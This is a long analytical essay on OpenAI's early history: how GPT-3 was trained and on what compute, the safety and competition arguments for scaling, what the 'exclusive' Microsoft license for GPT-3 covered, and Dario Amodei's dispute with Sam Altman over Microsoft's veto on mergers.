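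The GPT-3 team listed in its paper who did what. It credited Amodei with designing and leading the research, and Kaplan and McCandlish with first predicting that a giant language model would keep improving. Clark led the analysis of GPT-3's possible social effects, which doesn't show that he asked for the model. These credits are better evidence than later recollections because the team wrote them before the split, when nobody had a rival company to promote or a departure to justify.

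Enthusiasm for scale extended beyond Amodei's group. The same list names Ilya Sutskever, who stayed at OpenAI, as an early advocate of scaling up models of this kind, and most of the 31 authors did not co-found Anthropic. Amodei did lead the project, and some people in Silicon Valley see him as the visionary who pioneered GPT-3, according to the newsletter Big Technology.

### Ten thousand GPUs for twelve days

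Microsoft announced the supercomputer on May 19, 2020, at its Build developer conference (The Next Web, *Microsoft just built ‘one of the top five most powerful’ supercomputers*, 2020). OpenAI published the GPT-3 paper the same month, so it must have been using Microsoft's hardware for some time before the announcement.

Microsoft built a supercomputer exclusively for OpenAI. It described the machine as a single system with more than 285,000 processor cores, 10,000 GPUs, and a network connection of 400 gigabits per second for each GPU server. Microsoft said it would have ranked among the top five on the TOP500, a public list of the world's fastest supercomputers. Altman said OpenAI had worked out what its "dream system" would look like "and then Microsoft was able to build it."

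Training GPT-3 took an estimated 3.15 × 10²³ or so operations. Each weight takes part in about six operations for each token of training text, two to make the prediction and four to work out the correction. GPT-3 has 175 billion weights, and OpenAI trained it on 300 billion tokens, so the total is about 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) gives almost the same figure, 3.14 × 10²³.

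OpenAI used V100s, a GPU made by Nvidia with a peak speed of 125 trillion operations per second. Chips in a large cluster spend much of their time waiting for data and for each other, so suppose they averaged 25% of the peak:

- one chip does 31.25 trillion useful operations per second;
- 10,000 chips do 3.125 × 10¹⁷ per second;
- 3.14 × 10²³ ÷ 3.125 × 10¹⁷ is about a million seconds, or just under 12 days.

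The actual training run probably took longer, because OpenAI used only part of the cluster. At the same efficiency, training would have taken nearly four months on 1,000 chips and 318 years on a single chip.

OpenAI did not publish the number of operations used to train GPT-2. The closest comparison is a version of GPT-3 with 1.3 billion weights, slightly fewer than GPT-2 has. Training that version took 2.38 × 10²¹ operations, and the full GPT-3 took 132 times as many. The whole supercomputer could have trained the smaller version in about two hours. GPT-2 learned from far less text, but OpenAI did not say how many times it went over that text, so the exact ratio between GPT-3 and GPT-2 is uncertain. A reasonable guess is that GPT-3 took more than 100 times as many operations.

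GPT-3's weights take up about 350 gigabytes at two bytes each, and a V100 chip holds at most 32 gigabytes, so the weights alone require at least 11 chips. Training requires even more memory. Engineers therefore have to divide the model among many chips. They also run several copies of the model at once on different batches of text and average the copies' corrections after each step.

Training GPT-3 took about 94,000 such steps, each lasting around 11 seconds in the estimate above. Sending a full set of corrections takes seven seconds over one 400-gigabit connection, but almost five minutes over an ordinary 10-gigabit one. Repeating the longer delay at every step would stretch the 12 days to about ten months. Real systems divide this traffic among many connections, so the comparison exaggerates the delay, but it shows why OpenAI couldn't just rent 10,000 separate GPUs.

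The training run itself was cheap compared with Microsoft's investment. It used about 2.8 million GPU-hours, which would cost $4.2 million at an assumed price of $1.50 an hour. That is less than OpenAI spent on cloud computing in the 2017 tax year. Failed runs and experiments would add to the cost, although the seven smaller versions of GPT-3 together needed only 14% as many operations as the full model. Even if the true cost was ten times higher, it was a small fraction of Microsoft's $1 billion. But GPT-3 also required someone to build a very expensive machine and let OpenAI use it. The rest of Microsoft's money was for salaries and work after GPT-3.

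### Why people worried about AI wanted a bigger model

Karen Hao writes in *Gods and Demons*, a chapter of her book *Empire of AI* (2025), that much of what later made OpenAI commercially successful began as safety work. Her examples are scaling laws, code generation, and reinforcement learning from human feedback. In the last, people compare a model's answers, and the model is trained to give the kind they prefer.

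The safety argument for studying scaling laws is that they help with forecasting. If researchers know how quickly models improve with compute, they can anticipate powerful systems and prepare for them, instead of learning what a model can do only after someone has built it. This is a good reason to measure the trend but a weaker reason to build the largest model, since Kaplan and colleagues could measure the trend using smaller ones.

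A stronger reason to build the large model was to give researchers a capable system to study. Amodei's team steered models away from harmful output using human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers. Those comparisons are useful only if the answers are sensible, and some failures may appear only in capable systems. GPT-3 could often pick up a task from a few examples in its input, an ability that was mostly absent in GPT-2, according to *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report*. Averaged over 42 benchmarks, performance with examples also improved faster with model size than performance without them. A researcher with only GPT-2 would have had little chance to study this ability.

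Another argument for training large models concerned competition. If intelligence depends mainly on scale, no secret insight protects the leader, and any company with enough money can build the same thing. OpenAI had already said in its charter that it needed to be at the cutting edge of AI capabilities. On this view, a cautious lab that declined to train a large model would not stop others from building one, and would lose its influence over how people used it.

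A related worry is what people in AI safety call a hardware overhang. If chips become cheaper and more plentiful for years while nobody trains a very large model, capabilities could jump much further when someone finally does than if labs had scaled up gradually. Hao notes that OpenAI used the term in its 2021 research road map. But the argument favors steady growth, and GPT-3 was more than a hundred times larger than the model before it.

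Amodei supported scaling but was cautious about release, a position Hao summarizes as accelerating the development of AI while throttling its adoption. The position is coherent if the lab can keep a powerful model out of general use while it studies the risks. It helps explain how Amodei could lead the work on GPT-3 and then object to how OpenAI sold access to it.

The main objection to building GPT-3 is that it speeds up everyone else. The pseudonymous writer Gwern pointed out in *The Scaling Hypothesis* that GPT-3 was the largest neural network yet by more than an order of magnitude. When Microsoft announced the supercomputer, the largest publicly available language model was Microsoft's own Turing model, with 17 billion weights. Google may well have had the hardware to train a model like GPT-3, but it had not announced one, so the claim that somebody else was about to do it looks weak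 for 2020. Many people had expected diminishing returns from a model this size. OpenAI proved them wrong in public, which gave its competitors a good reason to try the same thing.

GPT-3 also drew people into safety work. Hao cites estimates that funding for AI safety research from effective altruists (a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good) passed $100 million in both 2021 and 2022. It had averaged less than half that per year over the previous seven years. She thinks the leap from GPT-2 to GPT-3 contributed by making the risks seem more urgent. But a new fortune from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX was arriving at the same time, so it is hard to say how much of the increase was due to GPT-3. Scaring people into funding safety research would also be an odd main justification for building something dangerous.

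The case for building first also depends on who controls the result. Amodei directed the research at a company Altman ran. If Amodei could not decide when OpenAI released a model or to whom, he might get the fast development he wanted without the slow adoption that was supposed to make it safe. Some OpenAI employees now call the Amodeis hypocrites for warning about AI while speeding up the race, according to 龙. The tension they point to is real, although they work for a rival.

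### Who was against it

Opposition to scale is easier to find outside OpenAI than inside it. Gwern admits to being among those surprised by GPT-3's success. In To Vima, Hagey and Jin describe a long fight inside the lab over who could work on the language models, but Brockman, who lost, wanted to join the project, not stop it.

Other projects competed for attention and presumably for computing time. Hagey and Jin report that in November 2019 Altman told the board that Amodei had promised to stop disparaging projects that he doubted but colleagues wanted to pursue. Amodei and these colleagues evidently disagreed about which research OpenAI should back, which fits with Amodei wanting more of the compute for his own line of work.

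Hao describes a different kind of resistance that arose later, when many safety-minded people came to feel that OpenAI had co-opted their work and twisted it into something contrary to their values. They objected to what OpenAI did with the results, which doesn't show that they opposed training large models in 2019.

### Scale, money and terms

The future Anthropic founders who led the research clearly wanted to train models at large scale, but that doesn't mean they wanted Microsoft to supply the computing power, or agreed with its conditions. A researcher can ask for 10,000 GPUs without caring who owns them, and can want a company's money while objecting to its contract.

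| People | Training at GPT-3's scale | Microsoft's money | Microsoft's terms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dario Amodei | Argued for it and led the work | Apparently willing, on conditions | Fought a veto over mergers |
| Kaplan, McCandlish and Brown | Predicted the gains or built the model | No known role | No known role |
| Daniela Amodei and Clark | Worked on language models or their effects | No known role | No known role in the talks |
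| Altman | Supported it | Negotiated for it | Accepted them |
| Brockman | Supported it | Announced the deal | Defended them in public |
| Sutskever | Advocated it early | No known role | No known role |

OpenAI was also seeking computing power before it built large language models, and in 2017 it requested servers for Dota 2. Altman would probably still have looked for a large investor if Amodei had never written his essay, though OpenAI might have used the computing power for something other than GPT-3.

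It is less certain whether Amodei wanted Microsoft's money. During the talks he pressed for Microsoft to have no veto over a future acquisition of OpenAI, because an acquisition was the most likely way to carry out the merge-and-assist clause. Farrow and Marantz, whom thezvi quotes, also report that he gave Altman a ranked list of safety demands that included preserving the clause. His bargaining suggests that he wanted the deal signed on better terms, but he may have been trying to limit the damage from a deal he could not stop. He also disliked OpenAI's turn toward commerce.

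Amodei had given up on Altman and the Microsoft partnership, but his plans for leaving suggest that he still wanted scale and did not object to raising huge sums in itself. Before leaving, the group used a private Slack channel to discuss where they would find money and how many GPUs they would need, according to 量子位. In the vision he wrote for Anthropic in 2021, Amodei imagined a lab of about 50 people and estimated that building AGI would cost around $10 billion, ten times what Microsoft had invested in OpenAI in 2019.

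The evidence is strongest that he did not accept the merger veto willingly. But he stayed for 17 months after the deal and trained GPT-3 on hardware it paid for, which looks like acceptance in practice. How far that counts as consent depends on what Altman had told him about the contract, which the two men later disputed bitterly.

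## What "exclusive" meant in the GPT-3 license

Microsoft and OpenAI announced the GPT-3 license on September 22, 2020, but only Microsoft called it exclusive. In a post by Kevin Scott, Microsoft (2020) said it was teaming up with OpenAI "to exclusively license GPT-3". OpenAI (2020) wrote that it had agreed to license the model to Microsoft "for their own products and services", and that customers could keep using GPT-3 through its API as usual.

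Taken literally, an exclusive license would have stopped OpenAI from selling access to its own model. InfoQ's *Microsoft Obtains Exclusive License for GPT-3 AI Model* (2020) pointed out the mismatch. But Scott had also written that OpenAI would keep offering GPT-3 through its API, so the companies disclosed the same facts and differed only in wording. Microsoft probably wanted its cloud customers to know it had something Amazon and Google lacked. OpenAI had received tens of thousands of applications to use the API and did not want to frighten developers away.

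### Exclusive, sole and non-exclusive licenses

A license lets someone use intellectual property that somebody else still owns. The European IP Helpdesk's *Commercialising Intellectual Property*, a fact sheet for businesses, distinguishes these kinds:

| Kind of license | Can the owner still use the property? | Can the owner license it to anyone else? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exclusive | No | No |
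| Sole | Yes | No |
| Non-exclusive | Yes | Yes |

If an engineer licenses her patented pump to a factory under an exclusive license, she can no longer make the pump herself. Under a sole license, she can still make it but can't license it to a second factory. Under a non-exclusive license, she can do both.

In practice, people use the terms loosely. The European IP Helpdesk classes a sole license as a type of exclusive license, and notes that the categories vary between countries. The law firm Gowling WLG says "exclusive licence" has no statutory definition in English law, so the contract has to define it. The parties can also divide exclusivity by territory, field of technology, sales channel or type of product. The GPT-3 contract presumably falls under American law, but there too, nobody can tell from the word "exclusive" in a press release what the contract excludes.

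The GPT-3 license most resembles a sole license. OpenAI kept using the model and selling access to it, while Microsoft was the only outside company to receive a copy. In Gizmodo's *Microsoft Lands Exclusive License for OpenAI’s Astonishing GPT-3 Model*, a Microsoft spokesperson said the company had "unique access to the code behind the GPT-3 model". The spokesperson almost certainly meant the weights as well, because the code is of little use without them.

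The license could also have been exclusive in only one channel, with Microsoft alone allowed to build GPT-3 into software and OpenAI allowed to sell it only through the API. That might have prevented OpenAI from putting GPT-3 into, say, its own word processor, which a sole license would have allowed.

The companies never published the contract, so outsiders can't tell which it was. Outsiders also don't know the price, whether the license covered improved versions of GPT-3, or whether OpenAI could still give the weights to a university or an outside auditor. Gizmodo asked Microsoft which areas were exclusive and got no immediate answer. Five days after the announcement, CNN (2020) still found the extent of the exclusivity unclear.

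### An obligation from 2019

OpenAI described the license as part of the partnership it had announced the year before. GPT-3 was presumably the one pre-AGI model that OpenAI had promised in 2019 to license exclusively to Microsoft for a year. If so, OpenAI was fulfilling that promise in 2020 and did not look for other licensees.

The exclusivity would then have expired around September 2021, unless a later contract extended it. The court's summary of the 2019 contract describes an exclusive license to *commercialize* the model, yet OpenAI had been selling GPT-3 since June 2020. Either the contract made an exception for OpenAI's own sales or Microsoft agreed to one later.

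### Who could do what with GPT-3

A start-up that used GPT-3 through the API could carry on as before. It still needed OpenAI's approval for its application, and the API ran on Azure. But Microsoft could now build a competing product from the same model, and could alter the model in ways the start-up could not.

Universities couldn't get GPT-3's weights. They could apply to OpenAI's academic access program, which had tens of thousands of applicants and was admitting very few, but the program offered only the API. A researcher with API access can measure how often GPT-3 produces biased text but can't examine the calculations inside the model that lead to it. OpenAI later listed research on the internals of models among the benefits of open weights. OpenAI was already withholding GPT-3's weights before it announced the license, so the announcement didn't reduce universities' access, though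 it may have removed the chance that OpenAI would change its mind, at least for a year.

Microsoft gained the most from the license. According to MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI is giving Microsoft exclusive access to its GPT-3 language model* (2020), Microsoft could embed, repurpose and modify the model as it pleased. For example, it could retrain GPT-3 on a specialized programming language and run the result on its own servers. API customers could also train the model on examples, but only with OpenAI's tools, and they never received the retrained model.

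A rival cloud such as Amazon could not host GPT-3, for two reasons. OpenAI had promised in 2019 to use only Azure, so it could not run the API on Amazon's machines. The license also kept Amazon from getting a copy of the model and running it itself. Even if the license had been non-exclusive, the Azure promise would still have prevented OpenAI from running the API on Amazon's machines.

Amazon could, however, train a similar model from scratch. OpenAI had described GPT-3's design in its paper, and the license did not give Microsoft exclusive rights to the idea. Exclusivity could delay a rival with enough GPUs and researchers, but not keep it out of the market. Tech Brew's *Microsoft Will Exclusively License OpenAI’s GPT-3 Model* (2020) advised readers to watch for competition from Amazon and Google.

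### What Microsoft built first

Microsoft took eight months to put GPT-3 into a product of its own. AIwire's *For First Time, Microsoft Integrating GPT-3 Into Its Software* (2021) reports that Microsoft announced the first integration, in Power Apps, on May 25, 2021. Power Apps helps office workers build simple business applications without programming. A user could describe in ordinary English what an app should do, such as list every order above a certain amount, and GPT-3 would write the formula. Microsoft's *From conversation to code* mentions apps that reviewed gifts to nonprofits and managed travel during the pandemic.

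If the year of exclusivity began with the license announcement, two-thirds of it had passed before Microsoft unveiled its first GPT-3 feature, in Power Apps. Microsoft could have built that feature with a non-exclusive license, and perhaps just by calling the API.

OpenAI and Microsoft's subsidiary GitHub also introduced Copilot in 2021. It suggests code as a programmer types, using Codex, a model that OpenAI developed from GPT-3. OpenAI offered Codex through its own API that August, so Microsoft didn't have exclusive access to it.

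Later in 2021, Microsoft announced in *New Azure OpenAI Service combines access to powerful GPT-3 language models* that it would offer GPT-3 to Azure customers. It described its license as allowing it to integrate GPT-3 into its own products. The contract probably allowed Microsoft to sell access this way, although doing so seems to go beyond using the model in "their own products and services", as OpenAI had described the license. Azure is a Microsoft service, so that phrase can cover anything Microsoft sells through it.

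The new service competed with OpenAI's API. The European IP Helpdesk lists the licensee becoming a competitor as one of the risks of licensing. OpenAI could offer lower prices or newer models, but Microsoft already had large corporate customers and the security certifications they wanted.

### GPT-2 in stages, GPT-3 through an API

OpenAI had released GPT-2's weights only a year earlier. When it announced the model in early 2019, it withheld the full version because it worried about malicious uses such as phishing and disinformation. It started with a version with 124 million weights, reached 774 million by August, and published the full model, with 1.5 billion, in November.

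OpenAI called this a staged release. It would publish a small model, watch how people used it, and publish a larger one if nothing went badly wrong. In August 2019 it warned that malicious use of the 774-million-weight version could still change its plans. In a later submission to a US government agency, OpenAI (2024) said that seeing no significant misuse had given it the confidence to release the full weights.

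The Microsoft deal did not end open releases immediately, since OpenAI gave GPT-2 away four months after signing it. OpenAI gave up little by doing so, because other developers had by then released larger language models, as OpenAI acknowledged. According to MIT Technology Review, many people had suspected that OpenAI was holding GPT-2 back so that it could license the model later. The release suggests that this suspicion was wrong, or at least incomplete.

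OpenAI released none of GPT-3's weights, partly because of the model's size. GPT-2 takes up about 3 gigabytes and fits on one graphics card, while GPT-3 has to be split across many, so few universities could have run it easily.

But size doesn't explain why OpenAI withheld the smaller versions of GPT-3. One of them was slightly smaller than the GPT-2 model that anyone could already download, and OpenAI could have started another staged release with it. The small GPT-3 was trained on much more text and was probably somewhat better than GPT-2, so releasing it would have carried some extra risk. That risk seems too small to account for the change in policy, and the more obvious difference is that OpenAI had a product to sell in 2020.

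### The case for the API

OpenAI (2020) launched the API on June 11 as a private test, with customers including Reddit and the study-app company Quizlet. It gave three reasons for selling access to its models instead of publishing them:

- Revenue would help pay for research, safety work and policy work.
- The models were so large and expensive to run that only big companies could have used the weights, whereas small businesses could afford an API.
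- OpenAI could respond to misuse, which it could not do once people had the weights.

The third reason matters most for safety. OpenAI reviewed each application before it went live, asking who would use it, how risky it was, and how freely it let people generate text. OpenAI promised to cut off customers who used GPT-3 for harassment, spam, radicalization or astroturfing (faking grassroots support for a cause).

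OpenAI's later experience supports this argument. In its 2024 submission, it said it had worked with Microsoft to disrupt state-backed hackers who were using GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4. With the weights, the hackers could have run the models on their own computers, and OpenAI would never have seen them. OpenAI has a financial interest in saying this because it earns money from withholding weights, but the reasoning is sound.

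These are good reasons to sell GPT-3 through an API. They're much weaker as reasons to give one company an exclusive license.

A licensee will usually pay more for exclusivity, as Gowling WLG notes, but the owner gives up everyone else's fees. If, to use invented prices, Microsoft would have paid $50 million for an exclusive license and $20 million for a non-exclusive one, OpenAI would have earned more by licensing GPT-3 to three companies at $20 million each. Exclusivity might still have been worth it if nobody else was interested, or if Microsoft had refused to invest in 2019 without it. In the second case, OpenAI would in effect have sold exclusivity a year before it had the model, when neither side could know what it was worth.

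The argument about small businesses has no bearing on exclusivity, because they could use the API whether Microsoft had the only license or Amazon and Google had licenses too. Exclusivity mainly kept out large companies that could afford to run the model.

The risk of misuse is a better argument for exclusivity. Each additional company that holds the weights is another place they could be stolen from, and OpenAI can supervise one licensee more easily than ten. This is a reason to have few licensees and choose them carefully, but it doesn't explain why there should be exactly one, or why it should be OpenAI's largest investor.

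The license also weakened OpenAI's control in one respect. OpenAI could switch off a spammer's API access in minutes, but not Microsoft's copy of the model. If Microsoft had built something harmful, OpenAI would have had to rely on persuasion or the contract. Neither company said whether Microsoft's products had to pass the review that OpenAI required of API customers. OpenAI may well have considered Microsoft more responsible than a typical start-up, but it had justified the API by arguing that nobody can predict how people will use these models.

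OpenAI's stated reasons therefore justify withholding the weights from the public, and perhaps licensing them to a trusted company. The exclusivity is easier to explain as something Microsoft bargained for in return for its money.

### "The opposite of open"

MIT Technology Review wrote under its headline that the lab had been supposed to benefit humanity, and "Now it’s simply benefiting one of the richest companies in the world." The word "simply" is unfair, because thousands of developers wanted the API and some were already using it. The article's more serious argument was that advanced AI needs computing power only the wealthiest companies can afford, which gives them outsize influence over research and over the systems people use. OpenAI had seemed to offer an alternative that depended on neither corporations nor governments, and the license suggested that it no longer did.

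The magazine also correctly predicted that GPT-3 would be only the first model OpenAI licensed exclusively to Microsoft. Vice wrote that OpenAI had already drawn criticism for commercializing its work and keeping GPT-3's code private, and that an exclusive license to a company prone to acquisitions was unlikely to help.

Musk's criticism got the most attention. Two days after the announcement he wrote on Twitter, "This does seem like the opposite of open", and added that OpenAI was "essentially captured by Microsoft". He had an interest in the matter because he was developing AI at Tesla.

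Whether Musk was right about "open" depends on what the founders had promised. In its response to his lawsuit, OpenAI (2025) pointed out that its 2015 certificate of incorporation said only that it would "seek to open source technology for the public benefit where applicable". It also quoted a January 2016 email in which Sutskever proposed becoming less open as the lab got closer to building AI. He wrote that the "open" in OpenAI meant that everyone should benefit from the fruits of AI, but that it was "totally OK to not share science". OpenAI says Musk agreed.

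This is a strong answer to the complaint that OpenAI kept GPT-3's weights private, since Musk had apparently accepted in 2016 that it would withhold some of its work. It answers the complaint about exclusivity less well. By Sutskever's definition, OpenAI could keep its science secret as long as it shared the benefits widely, and a license that favors one company restricts who gets the benefits. OpenAI could reply that the API made them available to everyone else. That is partly true, but in September 2020 only customers OpenAI had approved could use the API.

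GeekWire reports that at a meeting in October 2020, within weeks of the license's announcement, Microsoft's executives discussed the perception that Microsoft was "effectively owning" OpenAI, and Nadella said they needed to give thought to Musk's perspective. The account comes from internal notes that the court cited in Musk's case. The notes show that Microsoft's leaders knew how the license looked from outside, but they don't show that Nadella agreed with Musk.

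Microsoft was partly responsible for this perception because it chose the word "exclusively". OpenAI's description of the same license would have attracted less attention. The perception did not deter either company, and in March 2021 they agreed on a further investment of up to $2 billion, which they did not disclose until January 2023.

### The license becomes non-exclusive

On April 27, 2026, the companies announced an amended agreement. OpenAI (2026) wrote that Microsoft would keep a license to OpenAI's intellectual property "for models and products through 2032", and that the license "will now be non-exclusive". This time, Microsoft published the same text.

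The word "now" implies that Microsoft's license had been exclusive in some sense until that day. By then the license covered OpenAI's models and products in general, far more than the single model in the 2019 agreement. The statement did not explain how the license had been exclusive. It still cannot have been exclusive in the strict sense, because OpenAI had been selling its own products throughout.

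Amazon and other rival clouds gained the most from the change, because OpenAI could now offer all its products through any cloud provider, so a start-up could buy access to its models from a company other than Microsoft or OpenAI. Microsoft lost its exclusivity but kept the technology, and Nadella told investors that it planned to "fully exploit it", according to eWeek's *Nadella Says Microsoft Will 'Exploit' Its New OpenAI Deal*. The university that wanted GPT-3's weights in 2020 gained nothing, because a non-exclusive license allows OpenAI to share a model with others but doesn't require it to.

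## What the future Anthropic founders objected to

People inside OpenAI objected to the Microsoft deal before the companies signed it. Dario Amodei complained that Microsoft could block a merger, which threatened the charter's merge-and-assist clause. Karen Hao reports in *Empire of AI* that staff concerned with safety learned Altman had promised Microsoft more of OpenAI's technology than they had understood, and that they feared this would make it hard to hold back an unsafe model.

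Amodei is the only future Anthropic founder identified as having fought the 2019 terms. His sister and Jack Clark quarreled with OpenAI's leaders about other things, mostly later. Any account of the founders' shared view of the contract in 2019 is largely a guess based on Amodei's views.

### The demand at the top of the list

Farrow and Marantz report, in the New Yorker passage that thezvi quotes, that Amodei gave Altman a ranked list of safety demands during the negotiations. Preserving the merge-and-assist clause came first, so Altman almost certainly knew how important it was to Amodei.

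Kevin Roose's Atlantic article covers the same demand, but its two Chinese summaries differ on what Amodei asked for. According to 龙, he insisted that Microsoft have no veto over any future acquisition of OpenAI. According to 量子位, he wanted the contract to say that Microsoft could not interfere if OpenAI decided to join another organization closer to AGI.

量子位 describes a much narrower request, under which Microsoft would have lost its veto over an acquisition only when the charter's promise applied. If Microsoft had given up its veto over every acquisition, OpenAI could have sold itself to Google for cash a year later, and Microsoft would have had no say. An investor could reasonably refuse to give up the veto entirely but still accept the narrower request.

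Amodei needed the promise in writing. OpenAI LP was a Delaware partnership, and under Delaware law a merger needs the approval of limited partners who hold more than half of the rights to profits, unless the partnership agreement says otherwise. Brockman described Microsoft's stake as less than a majority. If he was right, Microsoft could not have blocked a merger alone under the default rule. But OpenAI's agreement counted votes by money contributed, which gave Microsoft 85% of the votes and therefore a veto.

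### A rival close to AGI

Suppose the 2019 terms are still in force and DeepMind, Google's AI lab, comes close to building AGI. OpenAI's directors study DeepMind's work and conclude that it takes safety seriously and will probably succeed within two years. Events might then go like this:

1. The board decides that the merge-and-assist clause applies. Microsoft has no vote on this.
2. The nonprofit negotiates a merger with DeepMind.
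3. A merger is one of the Major Decisions, so the limited partners vote on it, and Microsoft votes no.
4. The merger fails, even if every director, employee and other investor supports it.

Microsoft would have ordinary business reasons to refuse the merger, so it would not have to argue that DeepMind was unsafe. The merged lab would run on Google's computers, and Microsoft would lose an important cloud customer and might also lose the return on its investment.

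DeepMind is a realistic choice for this example. It was OpenAI's best-known competitor in 2019, and Amodei considered moving there that year, according to 量子位. Microsoft was investing in OpenAI largely because Kevin Scott feared Google's lead. OpenAI's charter was therefore most likely to require a merger with DeepMind, and Microsoft had more reason to stop that merger than any other.

Microsoft might have agreed to a merger for a price. Suppose, using invented odds, that it thought an independent OpenAI had a one-in-five chance of paying out the full $20 billion. Its claim would be worth $4 billion on average, so it would refuse a merger that paid it nothing and might accept one that paid it $5 billion. But if the bargaining took nine months, it would use up more than a third of the two years that OpenAI gave as a typical trigger. Microsoft would also have no contractual reason to consider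 the harm that a race to AGI might do to everyone else.

OpenAI had said in March 2019 that all investors signed agreements putting the charter first, even if that meant losing their stakes. It could have appealed to those agreements, but Microsoft's lawyers would probably have answered that they governed the company's duties, not how a limited partner voted. Courts also tend to prefer a specific term to a general one when the two conflict. The narrow exception that Amodei reportedly wanted would have settled the matter in advance. If Microsoft really accepted that the charter came first, it should have lost little by granting the exception.

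Even without a veto, antitrust regulators would have examined any merger between two leading AI labs, and the rival would have had to want one. In November 2023, after firing Altman, OpenAI's directors discussed a merger with Anthropic. The talks ended within days, so Microsoft never had to vote.

### What OpenAI could do without merging

The charter committed OpenAI to stop competing and start assisting, and it could have done a good deal of both without Microsoft's approval.

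OpenAI's board could have canceled its training runs without asking the limited partners. None of the known terms required OpenAI to keep building larger models, though the collaboration agreement may have done so. The board could not have dissolved the company without the limited partners, so OpenAI would still have existed, with its staff, its models and whatever cash was left.

OpenAI could also have lent researchers to the rival or let the rival hire them. The researchers would have brought their knowledge, which is probably the most useful help one lab can give another. California does not enforce non-compete agreements against employees. In November 2023, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to follow Altman to Microsoft, so most of a lab's staff can at least threaten to move without anyone approving a merger.

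Sharing models would have been harder. During Microsoft's one-year exclusive license, OpenAI could not have licensed the model it covered to a rival for commercial use, though it may have been free to share others. If OpenAI had handed over its models, money and staff all at once, Microsoft could have argued in court that this was effectively a merger.

OpenAI could not have given away its computing power, because it rented that from Microsoft. Extra computing power would have mattered little to DeepMind, which had Google's machines, but a great deal to a small, careful lab with a good idea and few GPUs.

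The biggest loss would have been in how far a rival could trust OpenAI not to restart after stopping. For example, DeepMind might need six months to test a system before using it, with OpenAI three months behind. If OpenAI announced that it had stopped, DeepMind would have to rely on OpenAI's future directors, who might change their minds, and on an investor that would profit if they did. Unless the two had merged, OpenAI could restart in the first three months and still finish before DeepMind had completed its tests.

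Under Microsoft's veto, OpenAI could therefore still keep the promise as the charter worded it, but not in the most convincing way. Amodei told Farrow and Marantz that his reaction on finding the provision was "Eighty per cent of the charter was just betrayed." This is an exaggeration, because the merger veto did not affect the charter's other commitments, on sharing benefits and on doing technical and policy work.

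Amodei was right about the contradiction. In March 2019, OpenAI told the public that it was willing to merge with a value-aligned organization at its investors' expense. By June, it was closing a contract that let its largest investor forbid such a merger. The conflict is clear from the two documents' terms, whatever Altman and Amodei said to each other.

There is a decent case for accepting the veto anyway. A promise to stop competing has value only if the lab making it is a serious competitor, and without a large investor OpenAI might not have been one. This is a good reason to take Microsoft's money, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI could not get an exception for mergers under the charter. Microsoft feared it had fallen far behind Google, so OpenAI may have had more bargaining power than it realized.

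### The promise of technology

Hao's objection concerns products that OpenAI might build long before AGI. In the form she reports, it depends on several claims:

1. Altman promised Microsoft more of OpenAI's technology than staff had understood.
2. The promise was binding and covered models that OpenAI had not yet built.
3. OpenAI had no way out if one of those models turned out to be unsafe.
4. Microsoft would want to use the model anyway.

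If all four are true, OpenAI might find that a model was dangerous and then have to choose between handing it over and breaking a contract with the company that supplied its money and computers.

The evidence for an undisclosed promise is fairly good. In July 2019, Brockman told a reporter that OpenAI had no obligation to license any given technology. If OpenAI's leaders told staff the same thing, staff would have been surprised to learn of Microsoft's exclusive license. Hao writes in *Gods and Demons* that Amodei objected to Altman's "lack of transparency on the Microsoft deal". Amodei considered it immoral and thought such conduct could endanger humanity. But nobody has published a record of what Altman told staff about the licensing terms, so it is unknown how much his account differed from the actual terms.

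The promise was binding and concerned the future. When OpenAI signed, it had not yet trained GPT-3 and could not have known how well its next models would write propaganda or computer viruses. It was also still unsure whether to release GPT-2 in full.

However, the known promise covered one model for one year, which is far less than a right to everything OpenAI built. Its effect depended largely on which company chose the model. Suppose OpenAI finished two models in 2020, a harmless one that summarized documents and a dangerous one that found security flaws in software. OpenAI could license the harmless one and withhold the other if the choice was its own, but Microsoft would probably want whichever was more capable. It is unclear from the court's summary of the contract which company could choose.

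The exception for AGI, whose wording Willison (2026) traced in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, would not have helped much, because a model can be dangerous well before it counts as AGI. The security model in the example might be better than any human hacker but useless at accounting, law or management. It would not meet the charter's definition of AGI, so the exception would not apply.

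OpenAI may have had another way to avoid its obligations, since commercial contracts often let a supplier delay or withhold something that is illegal or unsafe. Brockman also said OpenAI would refuse any license that went against its mission. If the contract included such a term, this objection is much weaker. If Brockman was only describing OpenAI's intentions, staff were right to worry, because a company usually cannot avoid carrying out a contract by saying that its mission forbids it.

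A license to use a model does not by itself oblige the developer to train one, so OpenAI could also have avoided the problem by not finishing the model. But a lab usually learns what a large model can do only after paying to train it, and by then its investor expects to benefit from its investment.

The weakest part of the objection is the assumption that Microsoft would have sold an unsafe model. Microsoft had the right to sell it but no obligation to. It also had a reputation and large corporate customers to protect, and in 2016 it had withdrawn its chatbot Tay within a day after users got it to post racist messages. It might well have listened to a warning from OpenAI. Still, the decision would have moved from a nonprofit's board, which had a legal duty to the mission, to a company that had no such duty.

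GPT-3 was the first real test of this objection and gives it little support. OpenAI began selling access to the model in June 2020, three months before it announced Microsoft's license. Nobody has produced evidence that OpenAI judged GPT-3 too dangerous to release and then gave it to Microsoft because of the contract. If commercial pressure weakened OpenAI's caution in 2020, at least some of that pressure came from its own business.

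量子位 reports that in 2019 Amodei wrote in an email to colleagues that OpenAI's progress on safety might be only temporary and that commercial pressure would probably override it. The email is useful evidence of his views because he wrote it long before he had a competing company to promote. But it is about commercial pressure in general, and does not show that he thought a particular term of the contract would force OpenAI to release an unsafe model.

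### What Altman told Amodei

The accounts agree that Amodei wanted to protect the merge-and-assist clause and that he felt deceived. They disagree about what happened in between.

| | Farrow and Marantz, quoted by thezvi | Roose, summarized by 龙 | Roose, summarized by 量子位 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Altman's answer to the demand | He agreed to it | He said Microsoft would not accept it | He agreed to deal with it |
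| What Amodei came to believe | Altman had broken the agreement | Altman gave way to close the deal, or never asked, and then lied | Altman left the demand out of the contract and let him think the two sides had discussed it |
| The contract's wording | Altman denied that the provision existed, and Amodei read it aloud | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

According to the New Yorker, Amodei discovered in June 2019, as the deal was closing, that someone had added a provision allowing Microsoft to block any merger. When he confronted Altman, Altman said there was no such provision. Amodei then pointed to the provision and read it aloud to him. Altman told the magazine he does not remember this. According to 量子位, he also told Roose that he does not recall the dispute.

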